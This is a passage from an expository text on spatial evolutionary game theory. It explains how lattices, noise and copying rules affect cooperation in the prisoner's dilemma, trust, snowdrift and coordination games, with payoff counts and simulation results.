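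Two other mistakes are common. The first is averaging the frequencies over many runs, which can hide a real oscillation because the runs are at different points of their cycles. The test therefore has to use the variance within single runs. The second is including the relaxation time, which can make a temporary oscillation look like a lasting one. Runs that start from the same frequencies often swing up and down together at first, and these early swings do not shrink on larger lattices even if they later die away.

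### A network without distance

Suppose a game oscillates in a mixed population but settles down on a large lattice with the same copying rule. On the lattice, each player has only four fixed partners, and these partners live close to each other. Either difference could explain why the oscillation stops.

A random regular graph helps to separate the effect of having a few fixed neighbours from the effect of spatial arrangement. In this kind of network, every player has the same number of neighbours, chosen at random from the whole population. With four neighbours each, players have as many games, as many people to copy and the same range of possible payoffs as on a square lattice with von Neumann neighbourhoods, and their neighbours are fixed in both cases. The main difference is that the random graph has no spatial distance, so a player's neighbours are no more likely to be connected to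 each other, or to share other neighbours, than any two players in the population.

This greatly affects how far a change can spread. On a large square lattice, 2d² + 2d + 1 sites, including the player's own, lie within d steps of a player, or 145 sites for eight steps. On a random regular graph with four neighbours, the number is close to 2 × 3^d − 1 until it nears the population size. For eight steps this formula gives 13,121, more than all the sites on a 100 × 100 lattice. Parts of a lattice can therefore evolve separately for a long time, whereas every player on the random graph is only a few steps from almost everyone else.

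The comparison is fair only if every player has the same number of neighbours. In an ordinary random network, some players have more neighbours than others, so they play more games and tend to earn larger total payoffs. More players might also copy them. Either effect can change the outcome regardless of distance. For a lattice with Moore neighbourhoods, each player in the matching graph has eight neighbours.

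If the game settles on the lattice but oscillates on the matching random regular graph, the spatial arrangement is responsible. If it settles on both, having a few fixed partners is enough to make it settle. We can then test whether the partners need to be fixed by running the game in a mixed population, where players meet four new random partners at each update.

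## How clusters keep cooperators alive

In a well-mixed population, everybody meets the same mix of opponents, so cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma die out under both the Fermi rule and the replicator equation.

Unlike in a well-mixed population, players on a grid don't all meet the same mix of strategies. Copying puts players with the same strategy next to each other, so they form clusters, which are connected patches of sites with one strategy. Players then mostly meet others who use their own strategy. Strategies change only at the borders between clusters, so cooperators survive only if they do well enough there.

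Fixed neighbours alone are not enough to keep cooperators alive. Suppose the players stand in a row, each with one neighbour on either side, and do not play against themselves. Each cooperating neighbour is again worth 1 to a cooperator and b to a defector. A cooperator at a border has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, while the defector next to it earns at least b. Defectors therefore have the advantage at every border, and cooperators die out, as Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki note in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*. In two dimensions, a cooperator at a border can have more cooperating neighbours than the defector next to it.

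### Nowak and May's model

Nowak and May's 1992 model uses these payoffs on a square lattice with Moore neighbourhoods, synchronous updating and unconditional imitation. The temptation payoff b is written T in the general notation for two-strategy games. Each player also plays against itself, which Nowak and May justified by treating a site as the territory of an organised group.

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a defector facing another defector earns more than a cooperator facing a defector, but here both payoffs are zero. May writes in *Necessity and Chance* that giving mutual defectors a small positive payoff makes no qualitative difference.

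The outcome depends on two values of b, 1.8 and 2, which follow from counting neighbours. A defector at the corner of a large defector cluster has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b. The highest-scoring cooperators have no defecting neighbours and earn 9, including one point from playing against themselves. The corner therefore expands if 5b is greater than 9, which means b is greater than 1.8. Along a straight border, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 6, while a defector has three and earns 3b. Cooperators advance there if b is less than 2.

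Clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors can both grow when a defector earns between 1.8 and 2 times as much from a cooperator as another cooperator would. The clusters expand, collide and break up, so the pattern keeps changing, but the share of cooperators fluctuates around 31.8 percent from almost any starting configuration. In one of May's examples, on a 400 × 400 lattice, the share falls to this level from 60 percent.

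The figure comes from a rough calculation for the symmetrical pattern that grows from a single defector. At every generation t that is a power of 2, the defectors fill a solid square 2t + 1 sites wide. Over the next t generations, the square expands at its corners and erodes along its sides until it is a solid square about twice as wide. After i of these generations, the pattern is 2t + 1 + 2i sites wide and contains about 4 × 2i × (2t + 1 − 2i) cooperators.

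For large t, with s = i/t, the share of cooperators is therefore 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)². It rises from zero at s = 0 to one half at s = 1/3, then falls back to zero at s = 1. Its average is 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. May and Nowak could not explain why the same number fits the irregular patterns that develop from random starts.

### Counting payoffs around a block

If players don't play against themselves, the thresholds change but the mechanism stays the same. In a 3 × 3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, the central cooperator earns 8, those in the middle of each side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The highest-scoring defectors face the middle of a side, where they have three cooperating neighbours and earn 3b.

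A defector facing the middle of a side compares its score of 3b with the 5 scored by the cooperator opposite. If b is less than 5/3, it switches, and so do the defectors on either side of it, because that cooperator is also their highest-scoring neighbour. Twelve defectors switch in the first generation, and the block becomes a 5 × 5 square without its corners. The defectors at the four corners switch only if b is less than 3/2, because each touches just one cooperator, which scores 3, and two defectors that score 2b.

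When b is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block neither grows nor shrinks. The cooperators on its border earn less than the defectors opposite them, but they keep cooperating because they copy the best-paid player they can see. That player is the central cooperator, whose 8 points exceed 3b. Above 8/3, the border cooperators defect, and the central one follows a generation later.

A single defector among cooperators earns 8b, more than any cooperator, and its eight neighbours copy it. But in the resulting square of nine defectors, the central one earns nothing, those in the middle of the sides earn 3b, and those at the corners earn 5b. The outcomes in the table come from *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006).

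| Temptation b | One defector among cooperators | 3 × 3 cooperators among defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6/5 | alternates between 1 and 9 defectors | grows into ever larger squares |
| 6/5 to 7/5 | repeats 1, 9 and 5 defectors | grows into ever larger squares |
| 7/5 to 3/2 | stops at 9 defectors | grows into ever larger squares |
| 3/2 to 8/5 | stops at 9 defectors | grows along its sides |
| 8/5 to 5/3 | keeps growing | grows along its sides |
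| 5/3 to 8/3 | keeps growing | frozen |
| above 8/3 | keeps growing | disappears in two generations |

Smaller groups of cooperators are more fragile. A lone cooperator disappears at once, and a 2 × 2 block grows if b is less than 3/2 but disappears if b is greater. One group of ten cooperators can travel through a population of defectors when b is between 3/2 and 5/3, and if two such groups collide, they can start a large expansion of cooperation.

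When players don't interact with themselves, both strategies expand at temptations between 8/5 and 5/3, instead of between 9/5 and 2. Nowak reports that about 30 percent of players cooperate in this range from most starting configurations, close to the share in the original model. The share stays steady while the sites that cooperators occupy constantly change. Outside this range, the final share depends strongly on the starting configuration, so the deterministic model has a robust outcome only for a narrow band of temptations. Cooperators and defectors can also coexist on a hexagonal lattice, but Nowak found no such shifting balance there for this game.

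### The collapse near 5/3

*Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) measured how much these blocks contribute to cooperation. The simulations used the model without self-interaction on a 100 × 100 lattice with opposite edges joined. For each value of b, 1,000 runs started with random strategies, half of them cooperative on average, and lasted about 100 generations. A program then sorted the surviving clusters of cooperators by shape.

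At low temptation, about 94 percent of players cooperated. Most of the rest were defectors in thin lines that never disappeared. A defector in a straight line one site wide has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6b, more than the 5 earned by the cooperators beside it, so it keeps defecting. Those cooperators also keep cooperating if b is less than 4/3, because the cooperators one row further back earn 8, which is more than 6b. Just above 4/3, the line widens to three sites. Its outer defectors then have only three cooperating neighbours and switch back, which matches the pulsating lines Nowak observed at b = 1.35.

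Average cooperation fell to 43 percent at b = 1.60, 21 percent at 1.65 and about 0.02 percent at 1.67. When b was above 5/3, every cluster that survived in a stable state was a full rectangle at least three sites on each side. An average of 0.02 percent is about two cooperators per run, and such a rectangle contains at least nine, so at most about a quarter of the runs can have ended with one.

Segovia-Martin calls the collapse kinetic. In this explanation, the less regular clusters that produce most of the growth at lower temptations stop expanding near 5/3, and too few complete blocks form to replace them, although the blocks themselves do not become unstable.

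The payoff counts support this explanation for the first part of the fall. Between b = 8/5 and b = 5/3, a complete block in a field of defectors can still grow, since 3b is less than 5. But a defector with five cooperating neighbours now earns more than 8, the most any cooperator can earn. A defector facing the side of a block has five such neighbours if there are also two stray cooperators on its other side. At b = 1.65, this defector earns 8.25, and the cooperators next to it copy it. Irregular clusters are especially vulnerable because their edges have many such positions.

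Blocks of cooperators lose their ability to grow at b = 5/3, where 3b overtakes 5. The final drop in cooperation, by a factor of nearly a thousand, comes at the same point, between b = 1.65 and 1.67. Existing blocks survive on both sides of the threshold, so the term "kinetic" still fits in that respect. Cooperators would not take over completely between 8/5 and 5/3 even with more time, because defectors also expand there. Longer runs might close some of the gap between Segovia-Martin's 21 percent and Nowak's 30 percent.

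Segovia-Martin repeated the simulations on a random regular graph with eight neighbours per player. Cooperation stayed near 92 percent up to b = 1.10, then fell to 19 percent at b = 1.45. On the lattice it was still high at that value. Fixed neighbours can therefore sustain cooperation at low temptation, but the lattice sustains it at much higher temptation. The clusters that survived high temptation on the graph were mostly stars, each a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours. The central player earns 8, so its neighbours keep copying it even though each earns only 1.

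### What noise changes

Blocks of cooperators are resilient in large part because every player copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, or keeps its own strategy if its own payoff is highest. Szabó and Tőke's model replaces this rule with the Fermi rule and random updating. The following examples use the version of their model with von Neumann neighbourhoods.

Suppose b = 1.4 and a straight border separates cooperators from defectors. Each cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4, including the point it gets from playing itself. Each defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.4. At low noise, defectors readily copy cooperators across this border, while the reverse almost never happens.

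Under synchronous updating with unconditional imitation, the whole front row of defectors would switch to cooperation at once, and the border would stay straight. With random updating, they switch one by one, which roughens the border and gives defectors a chance to invade. The first to switch has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 2, while the defectors on either side of it now touch two cooperators and earn 2.8. If all but one site in the row switches, the remaining defector touches three cooperators and earns 4.2. The cooperator behind it earns 4 and those beside it earn 3, so the defector earns more than any of them.

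An EvoLudo simulation shows the same process on a larger scale. It starts with a broad stripe of cooperators, with the temptation to defect set near the level at which cooperators die out. The stripe first expands, then its edges become irregular and defectors break in. Small, compact clusters separate from the stripe and wander among the defectors. Clusters that happen to grow often split in two, while those that shrink tend to vanish because their members lose the benefit of cooperating neighbours.

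Szabó and Tőke found that the balance between these processes does not depend on the starting configuration. With K = 0.5, only cooperators remain if b is below about 1.27, and only defectors remain if b is above about 1.66. Between these thresholds, the population reaches a statistically stationary state in which both strategies survive. With K = 0.1, the upper threshold rises to about 1.85, and about half the players cooperate at b = 1.4.

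The lower threshold is more surprising, since a lone defector among cooperators earns 4b, the highest payoff on the lattice. Eventually a neighbour copies it. Each of the two defectors then has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, while the cooperators around them earn 4. If b is less than 4/3, one of the defectors soon switches back. If the original defector switches, the defector has in effect moved by one site. Small groups of defectors therefore wander at random, and they can merge when they meet. Copying errors can also split a group or eliminate it. If groups merge and disappear faster than they split, defection dies out.

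In Nowak and May's deterministic version, isolated groups of defectors stay where they are and survive. Random updating and copying errors let these groups meet and disappear, which helps cooperators when the temptation to defect is low. When the temptation is high, the same randomness hurts cooperators by roughening the borders of their clusters.

### How a strategy dies out

Close to the upper threshold, cooperators live in scattered colonies that move, split, merge or vanish. New colonies come only from existing ones, so cooperation cannot return once the last cooperator has gone. An infection without outside sources behaves the same way, because each infected individual may infect a neighbour or recover, and the disease cannot return after the last recovery.

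Physicists call this kind of extinction directed percolation, after a model of liquid seeping in one direction through a porous material. Very different systems follow the same law near the point of extinction. For cooperators, whose share is c and whose upper threshold is b₂,

c ∝ (b₂ − b)^β

with β about 0.58 in two dimensions. The share falls continuously to zero, but more and more steeply as b approaches the threshold. Halving the distance to b₂ reduces the number of cooperators by about a third.

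Szabó and Tőke measured β as 0.56 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 at K = 0.5, both consistent with directed percolation. Defectors disappear in the same way at the lower threshold, where they measured β as 0.62 ± 0.05 at K = 0.5. At K = 0.1, they did not observe the expected law at the lower threshold. They attribute this to the rates at which groups of defectors move, split and vanish, which change very unevenly with b when noise is low.

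The thresholds depend on the payoffs, the neighbourhood and the noise, but the exponent apparently does not. A simulation can therefore show a general pattern of extinction even if its exact threshold applies only to one model.

### The best amount of noise

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki removed the game against oneself, which makes it harder for cooperators to survive. In the example of the gap in the front row, the cooperator behind the gap now earns 3 instead of 4, so the defector, who earns 3b, does better whenever the temptation b is above 1. In *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), Hauert likewise concludes that space promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only for "a small but important parameter range".

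On the square lattice with four neighbours, the highest temptation b that cooperators can survive peaks at a K of about 0.32. It falls to 1, meaning that they survive no temptation at all, as K approaches either zero or infinity. At very high K, players copy almost regardless of payoff, so clusters bring little benefit. Cooperators also die out at very low K, where players hardly ever copy a neighbour with a lower payoff. For a fixed b slightly above 1, cooperators therefore survive only at intermediate values of K.

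Other lattices behave differently, even if each player still has four neighbours. Szabó and colleagues compared the square lattice with the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners. On the kagome lattice, cooperators survive up to b = 3/2 as the noise K approaches zero, and this limit falls steadily as K increases.

Counting cooperating neighbours gives the same value of 3/2. Suppose a triangle contains one defector and two cooperators, each cooperator's other triangle contains only cooperators, and the defector's other triangle contains only defectors. Each cooperator then has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector has two and earns 2b, which is less than 3 only if b is less than 3/2.

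Triangles help cooperators only if they form a connected network. On a third lattice, each player was linked to the other three members of a group of four and to one player in another group. No triangles connected the groups, and the results were almost the same as on the square lattice. Preliminary simulations of other structures fitted this pattern, with one exception. Cooperators survived at very low noise on the square lattice with eight neighbours and on the triangular lattice, where overlapping triangles span the whole system, but not on the honeycomb or cubic lattices, which have no triangles. The exception was a row of players with two neighbours on each side, which switched abruptly from all cooperators to all defectors as b increased, even though its triangles overlap.

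Cooperators also survived at low noise on a random network of overlapping triangles, which has no spatial distance. A Moore lattice has many triangles, whereas a large random regular graph has almost none. In Segovia-Martin's simulations, the lattice and the random graph therefore differed in both spatial distance and number of triangles, and either could explain the extra cooperation on the lattice. Those simulations did not use the Fermi rule for copying, so results obtained with that rule cannot show which one was responsible.

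### Trust between two roles

Clusters can also support cooperation between players in different roles. In a trust game, a trustor starts with one unit of money and can keep it or invest it with a trustee. An investment grows by a factor u, and the trustee can return a fraction r of the larger sum or keep everything. Investing is profitable only if the trustee returns that fraction and ru is greater than 1, but a trustee always earns more by keeping everything. In a well-mixed population, trustworthy trustees therefore decline as long as anyone invests, and eventually investment stops.

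Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, arranged the two roles like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Each player plays against its four nearest neighbours, who have the other role, and copies its four diagonal neighbours, who have the same role. Copying follows the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, and each player's payoff is the average over its four games.

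With u = 3, trust survived at r = 0.4 but not at 0.2 or 0.6. In a run at r = 0.4 from a random start on 600 × 600 sites, investment and trustworthiness first declined, then recovered and leveled off, with all four strategies still present.

Trust spreads in two steps at the border of a region where trustors invest and trustees return money. Trustworthy trustees at the border earn up to 1.8, while untrustworthy trustees on the other side earn little or nothing because few trustors near them invest. Trustworthiness therefore spreads first. Trustors in the newly trustworthy area can then earn 1.2 by investing instead of 1 by keeping their money, so investment follows. The reverse also happens, as untrustworthy trustees spread wherever they can exploit investors, and trustors near them stop investing.

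When the return is low, the second step fails because investors get back too little. At r = 0.2, an investor gets only 0.6, even from a trustworthy trustee. A high return weakens the first step. At r = 0.6, a trustworthy trustee with four investing neighbours earns 1.2, while an untrustworthy trustee with only two earns 1.5. At r = 0.4, the trustworthy trustee would earn more than the untrustworthy one, with 1.8.

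Wang and colleagues found that investment was most common when r was slightly above 1/u, at about 0.36 for u = 3, 0.2 for u = 6 and 0.105 for u = 12. In an earlier model, where each player held both roles and copied both strategies together, trust could not survive on a lattice. Separating the roles therefore seems to matter, although the chessboard arrangement works only for two roles and four neighbours.

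In *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a third strategy for trustors, the rewarder. A rewarder invests and pays an extra cost γ, and a trustee who returns money to a rewarder receives a bonus β. With u = 3, returning money costs a trustee 3r, so the trustee gains by returning money to a rewarder when β is above 3r.

Rewards can sustain trust at returns that would otherwise be too high for it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of trust at high returns to investors who tolerate a cheat. An investor with three trustworthy trustees and one untrustworthy one earns 9r/4 on average. If r is greater than 4/9, this is more than the 1 earned by not investing, so the investor keeps investing. The cheat then keeps profiting, and other trustees copy it. A large enough bonus makes it more profitable for trustees to be trustworthy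 than to cheat.

But a larger bonus is not always better. With r = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, trustworthiness was highest when β was 2, and all trustors offered rewards. Above β = 6, some trustors stopped investing again. Rewarders do not benefit directly from the bonus, and plain investors with equally trustworthy neighbours earn more because they avoid the cost of offering rewards. Plain investors therefore replace rewarders, their trustees stop returning money, and trustors stop investing.

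Lowering the cost of rewards, γ, did not always help either. With r = 0.5, rewards could survive only if γ was below 0.5, but the state in which all trustors rewarded and all trustees returned money occurred near this limit rather than at the lowest costs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a high cost makes rewarders give way faster to plain investors, who are then exposed to cheating and soon die out. The remaining rewarders then compete only with trustors who keep their money, and they win. The explanation is plausible, but the maps of outcomes rest on one run per setting on a 300 × 300 lattice. Ten longer runs at one setting (r = 0.6, γ = 0.1) agreed closely, but results near the boundaries between outcomes could still depend on lattice size or starting state.

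## Snowdrift and coordination games on a grid

In the prisoner's dilemma, a grid can only help cooperators, because they all die out in a well-mixed population. In the snowdrift game, cooperators survive in a well-mixed population, so playing only with neighbours can raise or lower their share. In coordination games such as the stag hunt, a well-mixed population ends up with one strategy or the other depending on the starting share of each, and a grid can change which one wins.

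### The snowdrift game in a mixed population

The game takes its name from two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing the road is worth b to each driver and takes work that costs c, which they split if both shovel. Two shovellers therefore earn R = b − c/2 each. A driver who shovels alone earns S = b − c while the other earns T = b, and if both stay in their cars they earn P = 0. Putting these payoffs into the formula for the interior equilibrium gives the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population:

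x̂ = (b − c)/(b − c/2) = 1 − c/(2b − c) = 1 − r

The cost-to-benefit ratio r = c/(2b − c) is each driver's cost when both shovel, c/2, divided by each driver's net gain, b − c/2. It rises from 0 to 1 as c rises from 0 to b. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) point out in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that when c is between b and 2b, the cost of shovelling alone exceeds the benefit, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In Sigmund's example, b is 40 and c is 30, so r is 0.6.

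Dividing all four payoffs by R gives R = 1, S = 1 − r, T = 1 + r and P = 0, which leaves r as the only parameter. In the hawk-dove game, r is the value of the prize divided by the cost of an injury, and the doves are the cooperators.

### Fewer cooperators on a lattice

In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* that a lattice often lowers the share of cooperators in the snowdrift game and can eliminate them. Most earlier work had used the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert 2004), an online companion to the article, presents the result as a caution against the belief that spatial structure always benefits cooperation.

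The simulations covered the whole range of r from 0 to 1. According to EvoLudo, the lattices were triangular, square and hexagonal, with three, four, six or eight neighbours per player. The copying rule was a form of proportional imitation in which all neighbours with higher payoffs compete to take over a site, so the comparison with 1 − r is fair. The qualitative result was the same on all the lattices, whether updating was synchronous or random.

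Roca and colleagues simulated the eight-neighbour case on a lattice of 10,000 players. The lattice raised cooperation only when r was below about 0.15. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) ran similar simulations in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations* and found the crossover nearer 0.1. Above that value, the share of cooperators was often more than 10 percentage points lower than in a well-mixed population, and no cooperators remained when r was above about 0.78.

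That last threshold follows from the payoffs of a single cooperator surrounded by defectors. The cooperator earns 8(1 − r) and each defector around it earns 1 + r, so the cooperator earns at least as much as each defector if r is no higher than 7/9, or about 0.78. In a well-mixed population at r = 7/9, 22 percent of players would still cooperate.

### Branches instead of blocks

In the snowdrift game, a player earns more by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so cooperators have little reason to form the compact blocks that protect them in the prisoner's dilemma. The table compares the two games on a lattice with Moore neighbourhoods. It uses Fu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator incurs a cost to give its opponent a benefit. If u is the cost divided by the benefit, the rescaled payoffs are R = 1, S = 0, T = 1 + u and P = u. Each table cell gives the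 payoff of a cooperator, then that of the defector facing it.

| Arrangement | Snowdrift, r = 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma, u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One cooperator among defectors | 4.0 and 1.5 | 0 and 1.8 |
| Long line of cooperators, one site wide | 5.0 and 4.5 | 2.0 and 3.8 |
| Straight edge of a large block | 6.5 and 4.5 | 5.0 and 3.8 |
| One defector inside a block of cooperators | 7.5 and 12.0 | 7.0 and 8.8 |

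In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn more than the defectors facing them only along the edge of a block. In the snowdrift game, they also earn more when alone or in a thin line, because a cooperator still earns something from each defector. The last row shows why blocks break up in the snowdrift game. A defector inside a block has the highest payoff in both games, but its lead is much larger in the snowdrift game. Under the rule Fu and colleagues used, a cooperator that compares itself with this defector copies it 38 percent of the time in the snowdrift game and 20 percent in the prisoner's dilemma.

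An EvoLudo simulation near the extinction threshold starts with a broad stripe of cooperators. The stripe expands at first and grows branches into the surrounding defectors. Some branches break off, and even single cooperators can persist. Once the border is irregular, defectors get into the stripe and thin it out until only a skeleton remains.

This fine mixing lowers the share of cooperators. A cooperator on a thin branch meets more defectors than it would in a well-mixed population with the same strategy frequencies, so its payoff from most neighbours is 1 − r instead of 1. Defectors meet more cooperators and earn more. The two strategies can then earn equal payoffs only if cooperators make up less than 1 − r of the population.

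### How a few cooperators spread

Fu and colleagues studied how a 5 × 5 block of cooperators spreads through a lattice of defectors, using random updating and proportional imitation.

In both games, the block of cooperators and the defectors around it first form a stable local pattern, while the number of cooperators hardly grows. The pattern then expands at a steady speed in all directions, so the number of cooperators increases with the square of time until they reach the edge of the lattice.

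The pattern of cooperators depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators spread as one connected cluster if the cost u is below about 0.06. At higher u the cluster splits into compact pieces, and above about 0.15 cooperation fails. Near that limit, a cluster needs about 60 members to survive. In the snowdrift game, a single cooperator has as good a chance as a large block. The cluster stays connected up to an r of about 0.35, then breaks into branching pieces, and at r = 0.7 most clusters consist of one or two cooperators.

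Fu and colleagues measured cluster shape by counting each cooperator's links to other cooperators, subtracting its links to defectors, and dividing by the total. A lone cooperator scores −1, a long thin line −0.5, and a very large solid block close to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma the average never fell below 0.5, so cooperators had, on average, at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. In the snowdrift game the average fell below zero at an r of about 0.32. Fu and colleagues suggest using cluster shapes to tell which game a real population is playing, since biologists often can't measure the payoffs accurately enough.

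### The copying rule and the strength of selection

Roca and colleagues objected to the contrast between the two games. Nowak and May had found that space greatly helped cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with unconditional imitation, whereas Hauert and Doebeli had found that it harmed cooperation in the snowdrift game with a proportional rule. When Roca and colleagues applied the same rule to both games, the results were similar. Space helped cooperation at low temptation and harmed it at high temptation, with the change at T = 1.15 under the proportional rule and at about 1.7 under unconditional imitation. Timothy Killingback and Doebeli had used unconditional imitation, which explains why they reported in 1996 that space favours doves in the hawk-dove game.

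The objection is right about the size of the benefit but does not explain the branches, because Fu and colleagues used one rule for both games and the cluster shapes still differed. They also point out that Nowak and May's payoffs lie exactly on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, where we should expect little difference.

Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, found that changing the update rule can reverse the lattice's effect on cooperation. Players interacted in groups of five drawn from Moore neighbourhoods, and each extra cooperator in a group added less benefit than the one before. Hauert chose three sets of payoffs for which half of a well-mixed population would cooperate. With proportional imitation on a lattice, the share of cooperators fell to about a third for one set, stayed about the same for another, and rose for the third until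 defectors survived only in patches. With two update rules based on reproduction, the lattice increased cooperation in all three cases.

One of those rules was death-birth updating. According to Hauert, it has this effect because the players competing for an empty site are usually on different sides of it and aren't neighbours. A cooperator therefore usually hasn't raised the payoff of the defector it is competing against, as it would have under direct imitation.

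In 2002, Hauert surveyed all two-strategy games on 51 × 51 lattices and found that the more random the copying rule, the closer the results came to those of a well-mixed population. His runs lasted only 48 generations, which is too short for some payoffs near a transition. Roca and colleagues ran theirs for 10,000 generations and reached a similar conclusion with the Fermi rule. As they raised the noise K from 0.1 to 100, the lattice had less effect, and its effects on the snowdrift game and the stag hunt became more alike.

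Hisashi Ohtsuki and Nowak derived a formula for very weak selection on random regular graphs with k neighbours per player. When players compare themselves with one neighbour at a time, the share of cooperators in the snowdrift game changes from 1 − r in a well-mixed population to 1 − r + (1 − 2r)/(k − 2) on the graph. The network therefore raises the share of cooperators if r is below one half and lowers it if r is above one half. With eight neighbours and r = 0.7, the share falls from 30 to about 23 percent.

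Most of the lattice's effect can disappear when players don't copy one another. Under a best-response rule with eight neighbours, a player cooperates if fewer than 8(1 − r) neighbours cooperate. Because the number of cooperating neighbours must be a whole number, the condition changes only when r passes a multiple of 1/8, and the share of cooperators falls in steps as r rises. Roca and colleagues found that these steps stay close to the line 1 − r on lattices and several other networks.

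### Coordination games and moving borders

In a coordination game, players do best by doing what others do. Roca and colleagues use the example of a stag hunt with R = 1, S = −0.65, T = 0.65 and P = 0. Its interior equilibrium is at a cooperator fraction of 0.65, so the replicator equation has two stable outcomes: everyone cooperates if more than 65 percent do so at the start, and everyone defects if fewer do.

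On a lattice, different strategies can take hold in different regions. Their overall frequencies then matter less than what happens at the border between two regions, and one strategy can spread everywhere if its border keeps advancing into the other region.

Suppose the border is straight and each player has eight neighbours. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours, so it earns 5 − 3 × 0.65 = 3.05. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 0.65 = 1.95. Under unconditional imitation, the defectors on the border copy the cooperators, while the cooperators keep their strategy. The border moves forward one row per generation until everybody cooperates. In general, cooperators advance along a straight edge if 5 + 3S is greater than 3T, or T < S + 5/3 in Hauert's form.

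This needs only a block of 3 × 2 cooperators at the start, as Roca and colleagues note, because the players in the middle of the block's long sides have the same payoff as players on a straight border. If a randomly chosen third of the players on a 100 × 100 lattice cooperate, the lattice contains about 27 such blocks on average. In one of their simulations, cooperators took over from this starting share, although a well-mixed population would have needed nearly twice as many.

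Under a best-response rule, the same border moves the other way, because cooperation is the better choice only if more than 65 percent of a player's neighbours cooperate. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours out of eight, or 62.5 percent. It earns 3.05 by cooperating and would earn 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 by defecting, so it switches. The players in the row behind then face the same choice, and defection spreads. An imitator looks at its neighbours' earnings, which depend partly on players further back, while a best responder looks only at its own options.

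With proportional imitation, cooperators also took over the lattice in this game when half the players cooperated at the start. But the starting share still matters under this rule, because borders become irregular and a small block isn't guaranteed to grow. Roca and colleagues found that lattices with six or eight neighbours favoured cooperation in the stag hunt much more than random regular graphs did, but that a square lattice with four neighbours gave nearly the same results as a random graph. They attributed the difference to triangles of mutual neighbours. *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas* (2019) reports that even with four neighbours, full cooperation covers a wider range of stag hunts on the square lattice than on the random graph, so triangles can't fully explain the lattice's effect in every model.

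### Mistakes and the choice of convention

Economists had studied coordination games because they describe how a society settles on a convention, such as a technical standard. If players sometimes make mistakes, a population can switch conventions, and in the long run it may spend nearly all its time in one of them.

Glenn Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) showed how much neighbours can speed this up. In its model, players stand in a circle, choose best responses and occasionally make a mistake. The risk-dominant strategy is the better choice whenever at least half of a player's opponents use it. In the stag hunt above, the risk-dominant strategy is defection, which is better if more than 35 percent of opponents defect.

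Suppose each player has one neighbour on either side and everyone cooperates. If two adjacent players defect by mistake, each has a defecting neighbour, so both keep defecting. The players next to them then also have a defecting neighbour, so they switch, and defection spreads. Among 100 players who each make a mistake 1 percent of the time, the chance that two adjacent players start such a chain is about 1 percent per round. In a well-mixed population of the same size, 35 players would have to defect by mistake at once, and the probability of that is below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Both populations favour the same convention in the very long run, but only the one with neighbours reaches it in a realistic time.

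Defection can spread more slowly in two dimensions. On a square lattice with four neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border has one defecting neighbour, or 25 percent, which is below the 35 percent needed to make defection the better choice. The border therefore stays in place until a cooperator on it defects by mistake. The cooperators on either side of that player then have two defecting neighbours and switch, and defection spreads along the row.

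Lawrence Blume reached a similar conclusion in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993) for players on a lattice who follow the logit rule, a noisy form of best response. In a finite population, the share of time spent in a configuration is proportional to exp(E/K), where K is the noise and E is the sum of R − T for every pair of neighbouring cooperators and P − S for every pair of neighbouring defectors. In the example, R − T is 0.35 and P − S is 0.65. As K approaches zero, the population therefore spends almost all its time with everyone defecting, even though they would all earn more if everyone cooperated.

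Jacek Miękisz warned in *Statistical mechanics of spatial evolutionary games* (2004) that this kind of prediction can depend on the number of players and the level of noise. Suppose, for example, that players choose among three conventions, A, B and C. Two players earn 2 each if both use B or both use C, and 1.5 each if both use A. If one uses C and the other uses A or B, each earns 1. If one uses A and the other B, neither earns anything. Under the logit rule with vanishing noise, a population of fixed size is equally likely to have everyone using B or everyone using C.

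With a little noise, a few players are always making mistakes. If everyone uses C, a player who switches to A or B by mistake loses 1 per neighbour. If everyone uses B, a player who switches to C also loses 1 per neighbour, but one who switches to A loses 2. More of the possible mistakes therefore carry the smaller loss when everyone uses C, so a population mostly using C has more configurations available to it. On a lattice with four neighbours per player and K = 0.5, a population of 100 spends only about 3 percent more time near C than near B, but a population of 10,000 spends roughly 30 times as long near C as near B. A result for vanishing noise may therefore be a poor guide to how a large population behaves when its players make rare mistakes.

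### What mathematicians have proved

Simulations can't cover every payoff matrix or run forever. Nicolas Lanchier and co-authors have proved theorems about infinite lattices where each site starts with one of two strategies at random. In these theorems, a strategy wins if the probability of finding the other at any given site goes to zero over time.

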